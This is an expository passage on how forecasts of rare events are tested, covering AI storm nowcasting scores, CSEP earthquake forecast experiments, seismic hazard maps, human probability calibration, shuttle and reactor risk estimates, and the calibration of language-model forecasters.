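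*Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) tested StormScope, an AI model that forecasts radar images up to three hours ahead. The researchers checked how often radar echoes exceeded 40 and 55 dBZ, a measure of echo strength on which 55 indicates an intense storm. For the first two hours, StormScope was better calibrated at both levels than WoFS, an existing storm forecasting system. In the third hour, each system's simulations were too similar to one another, so both systems understated the uncertainty. A separate comparison with NowcastNet, another AI model, went up to the 99.9th percentile, which about one value in a thousand exceeds.

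Many other AI models produce a single map of future rain instead of probabilities, and researchers usually grade these with the critical success index. Munim, Saiem and colleagues (2026), in *A Free Knob*, showed how misleading the index can be for rare events. They studied SEVIR, a collection of storm radar data in which only 0.081 percent of pixels pass the highest threshold in common use. To allow for small errors in location, researchers often divide the map into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and count a block as an event if any pixel in it passes the threshold.

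This puts models that produce blurry maps at a disadvantage. A model trained to minimize squared error tends to average over the places where a storm might go, so its peaks are too low. In one storm, 94 blocks passed the threshold in the observations but only 16 did in the forecast. Such a model may put the storm in the right place and still get a poor score.

Munim and colleagues therefore adjusted each model's rain intensities so that heavy rain appeared about as often in its forecasts as in the observations. They fitted the adjustment on different storms from the ones they used for grading. It never changes which of two pixels is wetter, so it can't improve a model's sense of where the worst rain will fall. (They call this calibration, but it concerns the frequency of intense rain, not the accuracy of stated probabilities.)

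One test involved CasCast, which adds a second model to a blurry first one in order to restore sharp detail. Its developers reported that this raised the critical success index for extreme rain by 92 percent. In Munim and colleagues' own run, the gain was even larger, but it mostly disappeared after the adjustment:

| | First model alone | With second model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.147 | 0.307 | 109% |
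| After adjusting both | 0.264 | 0.298 | 13% |

The adjustment removed 88 percent of the second model's gain. Two other versions of the adjustment removed 105 and 106 percent, which put the first model slightly ahead. The gain was still useful, because people who need flood warnings care about how hard it will rain, but it was poor evidence that the second model was better at predicting where it would rain.

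The problem is worse for rarer events. Munim and colleagues trained a network to predict satellite images at six levels of rarity. The adjustment lowered the critical success index by 2 percent for an event covering 20 percent of pixels, but raised it by 251 percent for an event covering 0.26 percent.

The adjustment can also show skill that the original score missed. In forecasts made three days ahead, FuXi, an AI weather model, predicted 50 millimetres of rain in a day only 16 percent as often as it occurred. Its critical success index was 0.025 below that of the main physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. After Munim and colleagues adjusted both models, FuXi was 0.082 ahead. In a separate test on forecasts from 2025 and 2026, the European centre's own AI model, AIFS, led the physics-based model by 0.050 before the adjustment and 0.085 after it.

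The strictest version of the adjustment reversed the ranking in 64 of 450 comparisons between six forecasting systems on the SEVIR data. Munim and colleagues recommend publishing the frequency bias beside every such score and repeating the comparison after adjusting both models. In 2011, Ferro and Stephenson had already called for matching the frequencies, but the SEVIR comparisons that Munim and colleagues audited reported the critical success index without the frequency bias.

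## How are earthquake forecasts tested when large earthquakes are so rare?

Meteorologists can grade a tornado forecast the next morning, and the United States has hundreds of tornadoes a year. Seismologists wait much longer to test their forecasts of large earthquakes. Between 2011 and 2020, only one earthquake of magnitude 7 or more struck in or just outside California.

Seismologists publish two products that need different tests. An earthquake forecast divides a region into cells, often 0.1 degrees of latitude by 0.1 degrees of longitude, and gives the expected number of earthquakes in each cell for each narrow range of magnitude over a stated period. A seismic hazard map shows, for each place, the strength of shaking that has a certain chance of being exceeded, such as 10 percent in 50 years. Governments base building codes on these maps.

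Engineers usually label a map by its return period *T*, the average time between exceedances. If exceedances come independently at a rate of 1/*T* a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

*p* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

Setting *p* to 0.10 and *t* to 50 gives *T* = −50/ln 0.9, or 475 years. A 2 percent chance in 50 years gives 2,475 years. Shaking with a 475-year return period has about a 0.2 percent chance of occurring each year, and 37 percent of 475-year periods would pass without any. By the rule of three, someone watching a single site would need about 1,400 years without such shaking to show that the map had not understated its frequency.

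### Registering forecasts in advance

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) is an international project that tests earthquake forecasts. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025), a review, describes the kinds of test that seismologists use. In a prospective test, forecasters issue their forecasts before the earthquakes happen. A retrospective test uses past earthquakes, which the forecasters may already know about. A pseudo-prospective test also uses past earthquakes, but researchers fit the model only to data from before a cutoff date and test it on later earthquakes. Modellers who remember those later earthquakes may still choose a design that fits them, so prospective tests provide the strongest evidence.

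CSEP's number test adds up the expected counts in all the cells and compares the total with the number of earthquakes that occurred. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 models on the 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in the California region from 2011 to 2020. Some models covered only southern California and implied about 44 earthquakes there in a decade, but 13 and 16 occurred in the two areas used to test them.

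If the count followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 44, it would fall between 31 and 57 in 95 percent of decades. The chance of 13 or fewer earthquakes in a decade would be about one in 25 million.

But earthquakes trigger other earthquakes, so the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Seven of California's 40 earthquakes came within three days near Ridgecrest in July 2019. California had 83 earthquakes of this size in the 1990s, about twice as many as in the 2010s. Bayona and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a negative binomial distribution, which can have a larger variance than its mean. They estimated the variance from ten-year counts going back to 1932. For the area with 13 earthquakes, the estimated variance was 186, compared with 44 under a Poisson distribution.

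With that variance, the 95 percent range widens to roughly 21 to 74, and the chance of 13 or fewer earthquakes rises to about one in 500. The forecast still fails, but the choice of distribution changes the probability by a factor of nearly 50,000. The variance is uncertain because records since 1932 cover only about eight decades.

All 22 models overestimated the number of earthquakes and failed the Poisson version of the test. Bayona and colleagues mainly blame an unusually quiet decade. The southern models were also trained on an unusually active five years, with 22 earthquakes, including some from a large sequence in 2010.

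### Testing where earthquakes happen and how large they are

Researchers use the spatial test to check whether earthquakes struck where the forecast made them likely, regardless of the total number. They rescale the forecast to match the actual number of earthquakes, then score it by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the observed count in each cell. They also simulate 10,000 sets of earthquakes from the forecast to see what scores it would get if it were right. If the real score falls in the lowest 5 percent of simulated scores, the forecast fails. The likelihood test does the same for location and magnitude together.

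California's 40 earthquakes fell in 30 of 7,682 cells, so an average cell had about a 0.4 percent chance of any earthquake in the decade. A cluster of earthquakes in a single cell where few were expected can dominate the result. In December 2016, three earthquakes struck the same cell near Hawthorne, Nevada, where the best-performing model gave an expected count of roughly 0.002. One earthquake there would have lowered the model's total log-likelihood by about 6, but three lowered it by about 20 because the Poisson formula treats them as independent events.

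Bayona and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no version that scores only whether a cell had any earthquakes, which brought the penalty back to about −6. More models passed, but most still failed. The earthquakes had struck in places where the models gave them a low probability, and clustering could not fully explain this.

The magnitude test compares the forecast mix of small and large earthquakes with the observed mix. Bayona and colleagues left it out because all the models used the Gutenberg-Richter relationship, under which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude. Only five of the 40 earthquakes reached magnitude 6. If the relationship held up to magnitude 8, a region with 40 earthquakes above magnitude 4.95 each decade would have one of magnitude 8 about every 280 years. The evaluation therefore provides a good deal of evidence about forecasts of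 moderate earthquakes, but forecasts of the most destructive ones depend on extrapolation.

### What the prospective tests have found

The 2022 study also shows why seismologists insist on prospective tests. Sixteen of its models were hybrids, which combined the most successful California forecast of 2006–2010 with one or more others. David Rhoades and colleagues had fitted them to at most 31 earthquakes from those years. Researchers compare two models by information gain, which is essentially the difference between their log scores per earthquake. Three of the hybrids had gains over the older forecast of about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 in the original data, but −0.42, −0.71 and −0.68 on the new earthquakes. A gain of 0.5 means a hybrid gave the earthquakes roughly 1.6 times as much probability as the older forecast did, and −0.68 means about half as much.

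None of the hybrids significantly beat the older forecast, which simply smooths the locations of past earthquakes as small as magnitude 2. Combining models has worked better with more data. A global hybrid called GEAR1, fitted to 1,085 earthquakes of magnitude 5.95 or more, still outperformed its component models after 651 new ones.

Italy has run similar experiments. *Prospective CSEP evaluation of 1-day, 3-month, and 5-yr earthquake forecasts* (Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2018) covers five years, which included 83 earthquakes between magnitudes 3.95 and 4.95 but only 14 larger ones. The one-day forecasts were consistent with the number and magnitudes of the earthquakes. Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues reported the ten-year results in *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy*. The best models used information about faults and more than a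 century of earthquake records. The rankings were stable over time, which suggests that a decade was long enough to separate good models from poor ones. None of the models adequately described how earthquakes cluster in space.

The largest prospective test so far appeared in August 2026. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* tested 51,625 next-day forecasts made by 27 models between 2007 and 2018 against 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. About 95 percent of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two-thirds with their locations and 95 percent with their magnitudes.

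The first of those figures needs some caution, because it was about one-quarter in the preprint of *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*. The preprint used the same number of models and earthquakes, so the difference must come largely from the analysis. The Ridgecrest decade shows how much the assumed distribution can affect the result. Data on larger earthquakes are also still scarce. In supplementary material by Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, the comparisons for magnitude 4.95 and above use seven earthquakes in one period and six in another.

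Testing forecasts on smaller earthquakes gives a much larger sample. In *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*, Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026) tested an advanced California model on 17,655 earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more. The number of earthquakes forecast was generally consistent with the number that occurred, especially after large earthquakes, but the model did worse on swarms, in which many earthquakes strike without one clear mainshock. These results support the model's forecasts of large earthquakes only if the model correctly relates small earthquakes to large ones.

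### A gambling score that can reward saying "never"

CSEP researchers have also ranked forecasts with the parimutuel gambling score, which works like a racetrack pool. In each cell, every forecaster stakes one unit, putting *p* on an earthquake and 1 − *p* on none. Those who bet on the actual outcome share the pool in proportion to their stakes. If the average forecast is *m*, a forecaster's profit is

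- *p*/*m* − 1 if there is an earthquake
- (1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*) − 1 if there isn't

Higher is better for this score. It has practical attractions, because forecasters can skip cells and nobody has to agree on a reference model. But Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, proved that it is improper when three or more forecasters compete. If the true chance is *r*, the expected profit is

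(*p* − *m*)(*r* − *m*) / (*m*(1 − *m*))

When the average forecast is too high, *r* − *m* is negative, so forecasters can expect to profit by going below the average, even if they also go below the true chance. Suppose the true chance is 0.1 percent, close to what one model gave for a large earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster. Three forecasters say 0.1 percent, 0.5 percent and zero, for an average of 0.2 percent. Their expected profits are 0.0005, −0.0015 and 0.0010, so the forecaster who says zero can expect to earn twice as much as the one who gives the true chance.

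With only two forecasters, the score is proper, and the expected profit is proportional to the difference between their expected Brier scores. But the problem can return if researchers match each model separately against a reference forecast and then compare the profits. Serafini and colleagues calculated how forecasts of 0.1 and 0.033 percent would compare across 10,000 independent cells, each with a true chance of 0.1 percent. They stated a preference only when a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero.

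| Score | No clear preference | Prefers 0.1% (right) | Prefers 0.033% (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 79% | 21% | 0.05% |
| Log | 70% | 30% | 0.05% |
| Gambling, against a reference forecast of 0.5% | 67% | almost never | 33% |

The proper scores rarely show a preference for the wrong forecast, but most of the time they are inconclusive. If the true chance is 0.033 percent, they are inconclusive 85 percent of the time. Across ten thousand cells, the two forecasts imply only about 10 and 3.3 earthquakes. The Brier score establishes a preference for the higher forecast only if at least 13 earthquakes occur, and for the lower forecast only if no more than one occurs.

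This standard is stricter than the one used in the earlier tests between two fixed rates, which could separate 0.1 from 0.2 percent with about 9,000 forecasts. Those tests assumed that one of the two rates was exactly right. Serafini and colleagues instead ask whether the true rate is clearly on one side of the break-even point, which is more appropriate when both forecasts may be wrong. Real earthquakes cluster, so 10,000 cells would provide less information than this calculation assumes. Researchers can do the same calculation before an experiment to find out whether it has much chance of separating the models.

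### Bad maps or bad luck?

Critics attacked earthquake hazard maps after the magnitude 9.1 Tohoku earthquake of March 2011, which struck a part of Japan that the national map had rated as less hazardous than nearby areas. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, made the best-known case against the maps. Stein and Friedrich (2014) added that the 2010 Haiti earthquake, which killed more than 100,000 people, occurred on a fault that a 2001 map had rated as low hazard. A 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, shook the ground much harder than the map had predicted for the next 10,000 years. They complained that governments made costly decisions using maps whose predictions had "never been objectively tested".

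In *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) rejected earlier calls by Geller, Stein and others to discard the method behind seismic hazard maps. They thought the critics had confused observations of earthquakes with calculations of shaking. A surprisingly large earthquake may show that somebody misjudged a fault, but a hazard map shows how often shaking at each site is expected to exceed a given level.

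In *Bad maps or bad luck*, Stein acknowledged that the surprises might be rare events that should not count against the maps. If 1,000 cities were far enough apart to be independent, and each had a perfectly accurate map, about one city a decade would still have shaking beyond its 10,000-year level. Critics who start from famous disasters will find those cities and miss the others, so Christchurch alone can't settle the argument. But defenders can't call every failure bad luck, or no earthquake could ever count against a map.

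Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018), in *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, examined how well a perfect map would perform. They simulated many histories of shaking in an area and compared them with a map made from the same assumptions. The average over the histories agreed with the map, but single histories varied widely, and infrequent large earthquakes sometimes caused shaking far above the mapped level. The calculation behind the maps therefore seems internally consistent, but it is harder to determine whether its assumptions fit the real Earth. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), in *Why is probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) still used?*, argued that the maps agreed poorly with later earthquakes.

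### Using many places and old records

Seismologists can watch many sites for a shorter time instead of waiting thousands of years at one. If a hazard map is right, the share of sites whose shaking exceeds the mapped level in *t* years should be about 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the map's return period. That is about 10 percent when *t* is a tenth of *T* and 63 percent when the two are equal.

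This expected share is valid even if the sites aren't independent, but the usual margin of error assumes they are. One great earthquake can shake hundreds of sites at once, so a map's forecasts may look far too low just after it and far too high just before. The method also assumes that errors in different places don't cancel out.

*Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* pooled records from 143 stations over about fifty years. All three models tended to predict too many exceedances at the shortest return period but were compatible with the records at longer ones. The agreement at longer return periods is weaker evidence because exceedances are so rare. Even if every station had run for the full fifty years, we would expect only about 14 to record shaking above the 475-year level and three above the 2,475-year level, so a badly wrong model could still be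 compatible with the records.

Written accounts of damage go back much further than instrumental records. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, compared seismic hazard maps for five places against historical records of shaking.

| Map | Years of records | Sites expected to exceed the mapped level | Sites that did |
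|---|---|---|---|
| California, 475-year | 162 | 29% | 6% |
| Japan, 475-year | 510 | 66% | 27% |
| Nepal, 475-year | 379 | 55% | 7% |
| France, 475-year | 507 | 66% | 34% |
| Italy, 2,500-year | 1,008 | 33% | 3% |

If the maps were sound, each would be as likely to overpredict shaking as to underpredict it, and the chance that all five would overpredict it would be about 3 percent. Different agencies had made the maps and collected the records, so Salditch and colleagues looked for something the comparisons had in common.

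Several plausible explanations accounted for little or none of the gap. Allowing for local soil in California tended to widen it. Historians' records miss many smaller earthquakes that the map includes, but correcting for this closed only 10 to 15 percent of the gap. Hazard maps usually show the mean of many alternative models, which a few very high estimates can pull upwards. Using the median instead closed about another 10 percent.

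The main cause of the gap was the conversion from ground motion to intensity. The maps give the acceleration or speed of the ground, while historical records describe what people felt and what fell down, which experts rate on an intensity scale. The conversion equations work well for average ground motions but overstate the intensity of unusually strong ones, which contribute most to the hazard. Correcting this in California reduced the gap by 40 to 70 percent.

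Salditch and colleagues concluded that neither the maps nor the historical records were systematically biased, but their evidence does not fully support this. On the 475-year California map, a reduction of that size would still leave 7 to 13 of the original 22 percentage points unexplained. They inferred that the other countries had the same problem, but did not make the same correction for them. The comparison also assumes that the surviving accounts are reasonably complete. If nobody recorded strong shaking in a remote valley, the map's predictions will look too high.

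### Rocks that have not fallen

Some boulders are balanced so precariously that a strong earthquake would topple them. If a boulder has stood for 20,000 years, shaking that strong has presumably not occurred there in that time. This is another record with no events, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of such shaking of about 0.015 percent a year, or once in 6,700 years.

Researchers estimate how long a rock has been in its fragile position and model the force needed to topple it. They use these results to test the hazard model, which combines many alternative assumptions about faults and ground motion. Caklais, Rood and colleagues (2020), in *Earthquake hazard assessment uncertainty reduced by fragile geologic features*, removed the alternatives that were inconsistent with a rock's survival. For example, a rock would have only a 0.005 percent chance of lasting 20,000 years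 if shaking strong enough to topple it came every 2,000 years on average, so an alternative that implies this rate would be removed. An alternative that implies such shaking every 20,000 years on average would be kept, because the rock would have a 37 percent chance of surviving.

At sites in coastal central California, this lowered the estimate of shaking with a one in 10,000 annual chance by about 30 percent and halved its range of uncertainty. The oldest rock at Lovejoy Buttes, 15 kilometres from the San Andreas fault, is about 50,000 years old. According to Imperial College London's *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for Los Angeles*, the rocks there reduced the same estimate by 65 percent and its uncertainty by 72 percent.

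These estimates depend on when the rock became fragile. If erosion made a boulder fragile only 5,000 years ago, the earlier 15,000 years are not evidence of weak shaking. Researchers also have to allow for seeing only the rocks that survived, since those that toppled are no longer there to study. Several rocks on one hillside went through the same earthquakes, so they can't count as independent sites. The method also assumes that the fault will behave as it did over the rocks' lifetime.

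Still, the rocks can help test Salditch and colleagues' explanation, because researchers can compare them with a hazard model without converting ground motion into historical intensity. That conversion therefore can't explain the large overestimate at Lovejoy Buttes. Anna Rood, who led the study there, said the size of the mismatch "raises important questions about our understanding of earthquake processes".

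## How often did events that forecasters called nearly impossible happen?

Hazard maps come from models, but many small probabilities are people's judgments. Since the 1970s, psychologists have collected hundreds of thousands of probability judgments, including many that something was almost certain or almost impossible, and compared them with the outcomes.

The best-known record comes from Philip Tetlock, who spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. About 15 percent of the outcomes that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, according to the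 figure usually quoted from the project.

The scale was too coarse to show exactly how wrong the experts were. An expert who thought an outcome had a 4 percent chance had to choose between 0 and 10 percent, and 0 was closer. Even if the experts' beliefs were perfectly calibrated, up to 5 percent of the outcomes they rated 0 could have happened. If the 15 percent rate covers only those outcomes, it is at least three times what calibrated beliefs would produce. If "nearly so" also includes outcomes rated 1 (10 percent), experts may have believed some of them had a chance as high as 15 percent, and the error is smaller.

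The three-way questions also meant that few outcomes were rare. An expert might have to judge whether economic growth would be below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent or in between. An outcome picked at random from three has a one in three chance of happening. The outcomes the experts dismissed happened less than half as often as that, so the experts were better than chance at identifying unlikely outcomes.

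Tetlock later complained that reviewers had exaggerated the experts' failure. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the project never showed that experts did no better than "dart-tossing chimps". The project did find that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields and simple extrapolation from base rates. They did better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome a one in three chance.

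### Odds of a thousand to one

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein let people state much smaller probabilities in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977). Participants chose between two answers to a general-knowledge question, such as which of two causes of death was more common, then gave the odds that they were right.

| Stated odds of being right | Error rate those odds imply | Actual error rate |
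|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 19% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or longer | 0.0001% or less | 10% |

As participants' stated odds of being right rose from 100:1 to 1,000,000:1, the implied error rate fell by a factor of 10,000, but the actual error rate fell by less than a factor of three. Participants were also willing to bet money on their answers.

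Errors this large can be detected without a large sample. Even if the answers given at 1,000 to 1 were worth only 50 independent ones, we would expect 0.05 errors and see about nine. It is less clear how far the result applies to forecasting. A popular misconception can lead many people to give the same wrong answer with great confidence, and presumably few of the participants had any practice in telling odds of 1,000 to 1 from 10,000 to 1.

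### The Good Judgment Project

Practised forecasters did much better in a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. On average, people gave the outcome they considered most likely a 65.4 percent chance, and it happened 63.3 percent of the time.

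The most confident forecasts were the least well calibrated. Outcomes that people rated 95 percent likely happened 90 percent of the time. People said they were certain in 7.8 percent of forecasts, but were right in only 84 percent of those.

Forecasters made about 38,600 "certain" forecasts, of which roughly 6,200 were wrong. Even if "certain" meant anything above 99.5 percent, fewer than 200 should have been wrong. But the forecasts covered only 344 questions, an average of more than a hundred "certain" forecasts per question, so a few dozen surprising outcomes could account for most of the errors. The record is strong evidence that people were too certain, but it can't be used to estimate a precise error rate.

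The choice of questions also made claims of certainty unusually likely to be wrong. IARPA wanted difficult questions and tried to avoid events with less than a 10 percent or more than a 90 percent chance of happening, so anyone who claimed certainty was disagreeing with the people who chose the question. People are certain about many things that nobody would put in a tournament, and they are probably wrong about those far less often.

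The worst of these forecasts came soon after a question opened, when there was the most time for something to change. Moore and colleagues compare making them to swinging for a home run in baseball. An hour of training in probability cut the average overconfidence of people working alone from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points, and trained people working in teams were overconfident by only 0.7 points on average. However, in all of these groups, accuracy fell for forecasts near 100 percent.

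The project also identified superforecasters, the most accurate 2 percent of participants each year, some of whom later forecast risks from AI. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of how finely forecasters could distinguish probabilities. Researchers rounded the forecasts to a few evenly spaced values and checked whether the Brier scores got worse. Rounding to seven values made the average score 10.4 percent worse for superforecasters and 0.5 percent worse for untrained individuals. Rounding to 11 values, the scale that Tetlock's earlier experts had used, also made superforecasters' forecasts significantly less accurate.

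These results show that superforecasters' finer distinctions contained information, but they don't show whether superforecasters could tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance, because the Brier score barely penalizes confusing the two.

Forecasting platforms have records of forecasts at exactly 1 percent, but the early records were small. Among the first 71 questions to resolve on Metaculus, about 40 percent of users' final forecasts of 1 percent were for events that happened. Hundreds of those forecasts could concern the same few questions, so a few unexpected outcomes could produce a figure that high. Betting markets have much larger samples, though their prices reflect more than bettors' beliefs.

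### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Tetlock's earlier project also included some forecasts that nobody could fully score until 2022. Tetlock and colleagues asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions.

The questions covered slow changes but left out the least likely cases, such as Iceland acquiring nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for five of 42 questions about nuclear weapons (12 percent) and nine of 40 about borders (23 percent). Experts on nuclear proliferation did better than both the other forecasters and the base rates, but experts on borders did no better than the other forecasters.

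The scale again ran from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth. When some participants complained that it was too coarse for unlikely events, the researchers told them to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10 percent. As a result, 65 percent of the judgments were zero. Tetlock and colleagues later regretted using this scale.

We can still put a rough upper limit on how often the zeros were wrong. In 393 judgments, 83 about nuclear weapons and 310 about borders, people gave less than a 50 percent chance to an event that later happened. About 4,200 of the roughly 6,500 judgments were zeros, so even if all 393 misses were zeros, only about 9 percent of the zeros would have been wrong. The true share is probably lower, since some of the misses must have been forecasts of 10 to 40 percent. Honest rounding alone could make up to 5 percent of the zeros wrong.

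The sample is also smaller than it looks. The 393 misses involve only 12 distinct changes: three countries declaring themselves nuclear powers and nine border changes. Many are different people's forecasts of the same change, or one person's forecasts of it over different periods.

The 1997 group also forecast the chance of nuclear war within ten years. On average, the proliferation experts gave it 5 percent and the others gave it 13 percent. No nuclear war happened, so the experts scored better. But Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had happened, the experts would have had a worse log score, 3.21 compared with 2.63 for the others. They recommend the log score over the Brier score for catastrophic risks.

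### Space shuttles and reactors

Some very low estimates in engineering can also be checked against experience. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the space shuttle Challenger, found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher estimates and the managers the lower ones.

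The shuttles flew 135 times, and NASA lost two of them, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the chance of a loss was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the probability of two or more losses was about 39 percent. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the probability was about one in a million. Exactly two losses were about 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure as under the managers'. But the 95 percent interval for the loss rate runs from about 0.2 to 5 percent, so the true rate could still have been several times higher or lower than the engineers' figure.

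The managers argued, reasonably up to a point, that the record of ordinary rockets was a poor guide because a vehicle built to carry people received far more care. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care might reduce the rate to slightly below 1 in 100, but he doubted that the technology of the time could achieve 1 in 1,000, let alone the 1 in 100,000 that the managers claimed.

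NASA also kept changing the shuttle, so it is misleading to treat the 135 flights as repeated trials of the same machine. Near the end of the program, NASA analysts estimated that the risk had been around 1 in 10 on the early flights and had fallen to about 1 in 90.

The record of nuclear reactors is harder to interpret. In 1975, the US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so we would expect about one meltdown if that estimate applied to all of them. The usual count is five: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. If meltdowns were independent and one was expected, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4 percent.

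Defenders of the calculations reply that the three reactors at Fukushima failed because of the same tsunami. If we count accidents instead of reactors, there were three. The study's estimate implies an 8 percent chance of at least three, so the count isn't strong evidence against the estimate. Defenders also point out that the study examined two American plants, whose designs were very different from Chernobyl's. American reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one meltdown, and the study's figure implies a 22 percent chance of at least one in that time.

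These are fair points, but they don't fully justify the low estimates. Someone deciding whether to live near a nuclear plant needs to know the risk from all causes, and shared causes, such as a tsunami that disables several reactors at once, make calculated risks too low. Defenders can also easily find a reason to exclude each accident after it has happened. They could say in advance which reactors and causes an estimate covers, but testing it against a single country's record would still take decades.

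### Which of these records test 1 percent?

The records differ most in how small a probability the forecasters could state.

| Record | Smallest chance above zero that forecasters could or did state | What the outcomes can test |
|---|---|---|
| *Expert Political Judgment* | 10% | Neither 1% nor 0.1% |
| 25-year forecasts | 10% | Neither 1% nor 0.1% |
| Good Judgment Project | About 1% | Whether "certain" forecasts fail less than 1% of the time, but not 0.1% |
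| 1977 experiments | No fixed limit | Both, but for general knowledge |
| Shuttle | 0.001% per flight | Both, but only for large errors |
| Reactors | 0.005% per year | Neither, because the estimates were already far below 0.1% |

The shuttle record can test an estimated loss rate of 0.1 percent per flight, because at that rate the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been only 0.8 percent, but it can't distinguish a rate of 1 percent from 2 percent. The 1977 experiments are the only record here with many separate questions and stated probabilities of both 1 and 0.1 percent, but their participants were not making forecasts.

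### Language models at the extremes

Language models can make far more forecasts than people, and some now forecast about as well as superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reported this for a system developed at the investment firm Bridgewater, but found that the underlying models hedged towards 50 percent. Even when an outcome was certain, a model would often give it a 95 percent probability, on the grounds that something unexpected might happen.

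Alur and colleagues corrected this by extremizing the forecasts, or moving them away from 50 percent. One way is to raise the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, a forecast of 5 percent becomes 1.2 percent, and a forecast of 1 percent becomes 0.1 percent. Extremizing can improve the average score on ordinary questions while producing many very small probabilities that nobody has tested.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found the opposite problem, overconfidence, in language models' forecasts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated, but only 14 of the 20 answers it gave with at least 90 percent confidence were right. Another model gave 104 answers at that level, and about a third were right.

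The two findings are compatible because a model can be too cautious about settled questions and too confident about open ones. Neither provides much evidence about forecasts of 1 percent. A group spanning 90 to 100 percent confidence is too broad, and 20 answers would be too few even if all were at 99 percent.

Much larger samples are available. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) drew 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket. A model that gave a 0.1 percent chance to 5 percent of those 600,000 events would produce 30,000 such forecasts. If the events were independent, that would be more than three times the number needed to tell a rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.2 percent. The forecasts would be fairly cheap for models that don't search for news. In one recent experiment with 24 models, a forecast cost about 0.4 cents on average, so 600,000 would cost about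 $2,400 per model.

But most of those markets can't provide a fair test of a new model, because its training data may include the outcomes. After removing markets with little trading and subjects such as sport, Dai and colleagues had 11,355 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Their test set contained only 1,614 of these, because they limited it to questions resolved after the training data of every model they tested ended. Researchers could instead collect forecasts on new markets as they open and wait for the outcomes.

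Mistakes in recorded outcomes would still be a problem. If Polymarket had recorded the wrong outcome for one market in a thousand, a model's perfectly calibrated 0.1 percent forecasts would look half as high as they should be.

Simulated worlds avoid both problems. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran 15 cities in Micropolis, an open-source version of SimCity, and paused each one at two points. They gave 24 language models a written report on the city and asked about events over the next three to ten game years, including disasters. They then ran the game forward 1,000 times from each pause, with different random numbers, and counted how often each event happened. An event that happens in 10 of the 1,000 runs has a probability of about 1 percent.

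There were 940 questions about rare events, defined as those that happened in at least one run but in no more than 5 percent of runs. The average probability of these events was 1.5 percent. All 24 models overestimated them, with average forecasts between 5 and 30 percent, and each would have scored better by answering "5 percent" every time. More capable models tended to overestimate less.

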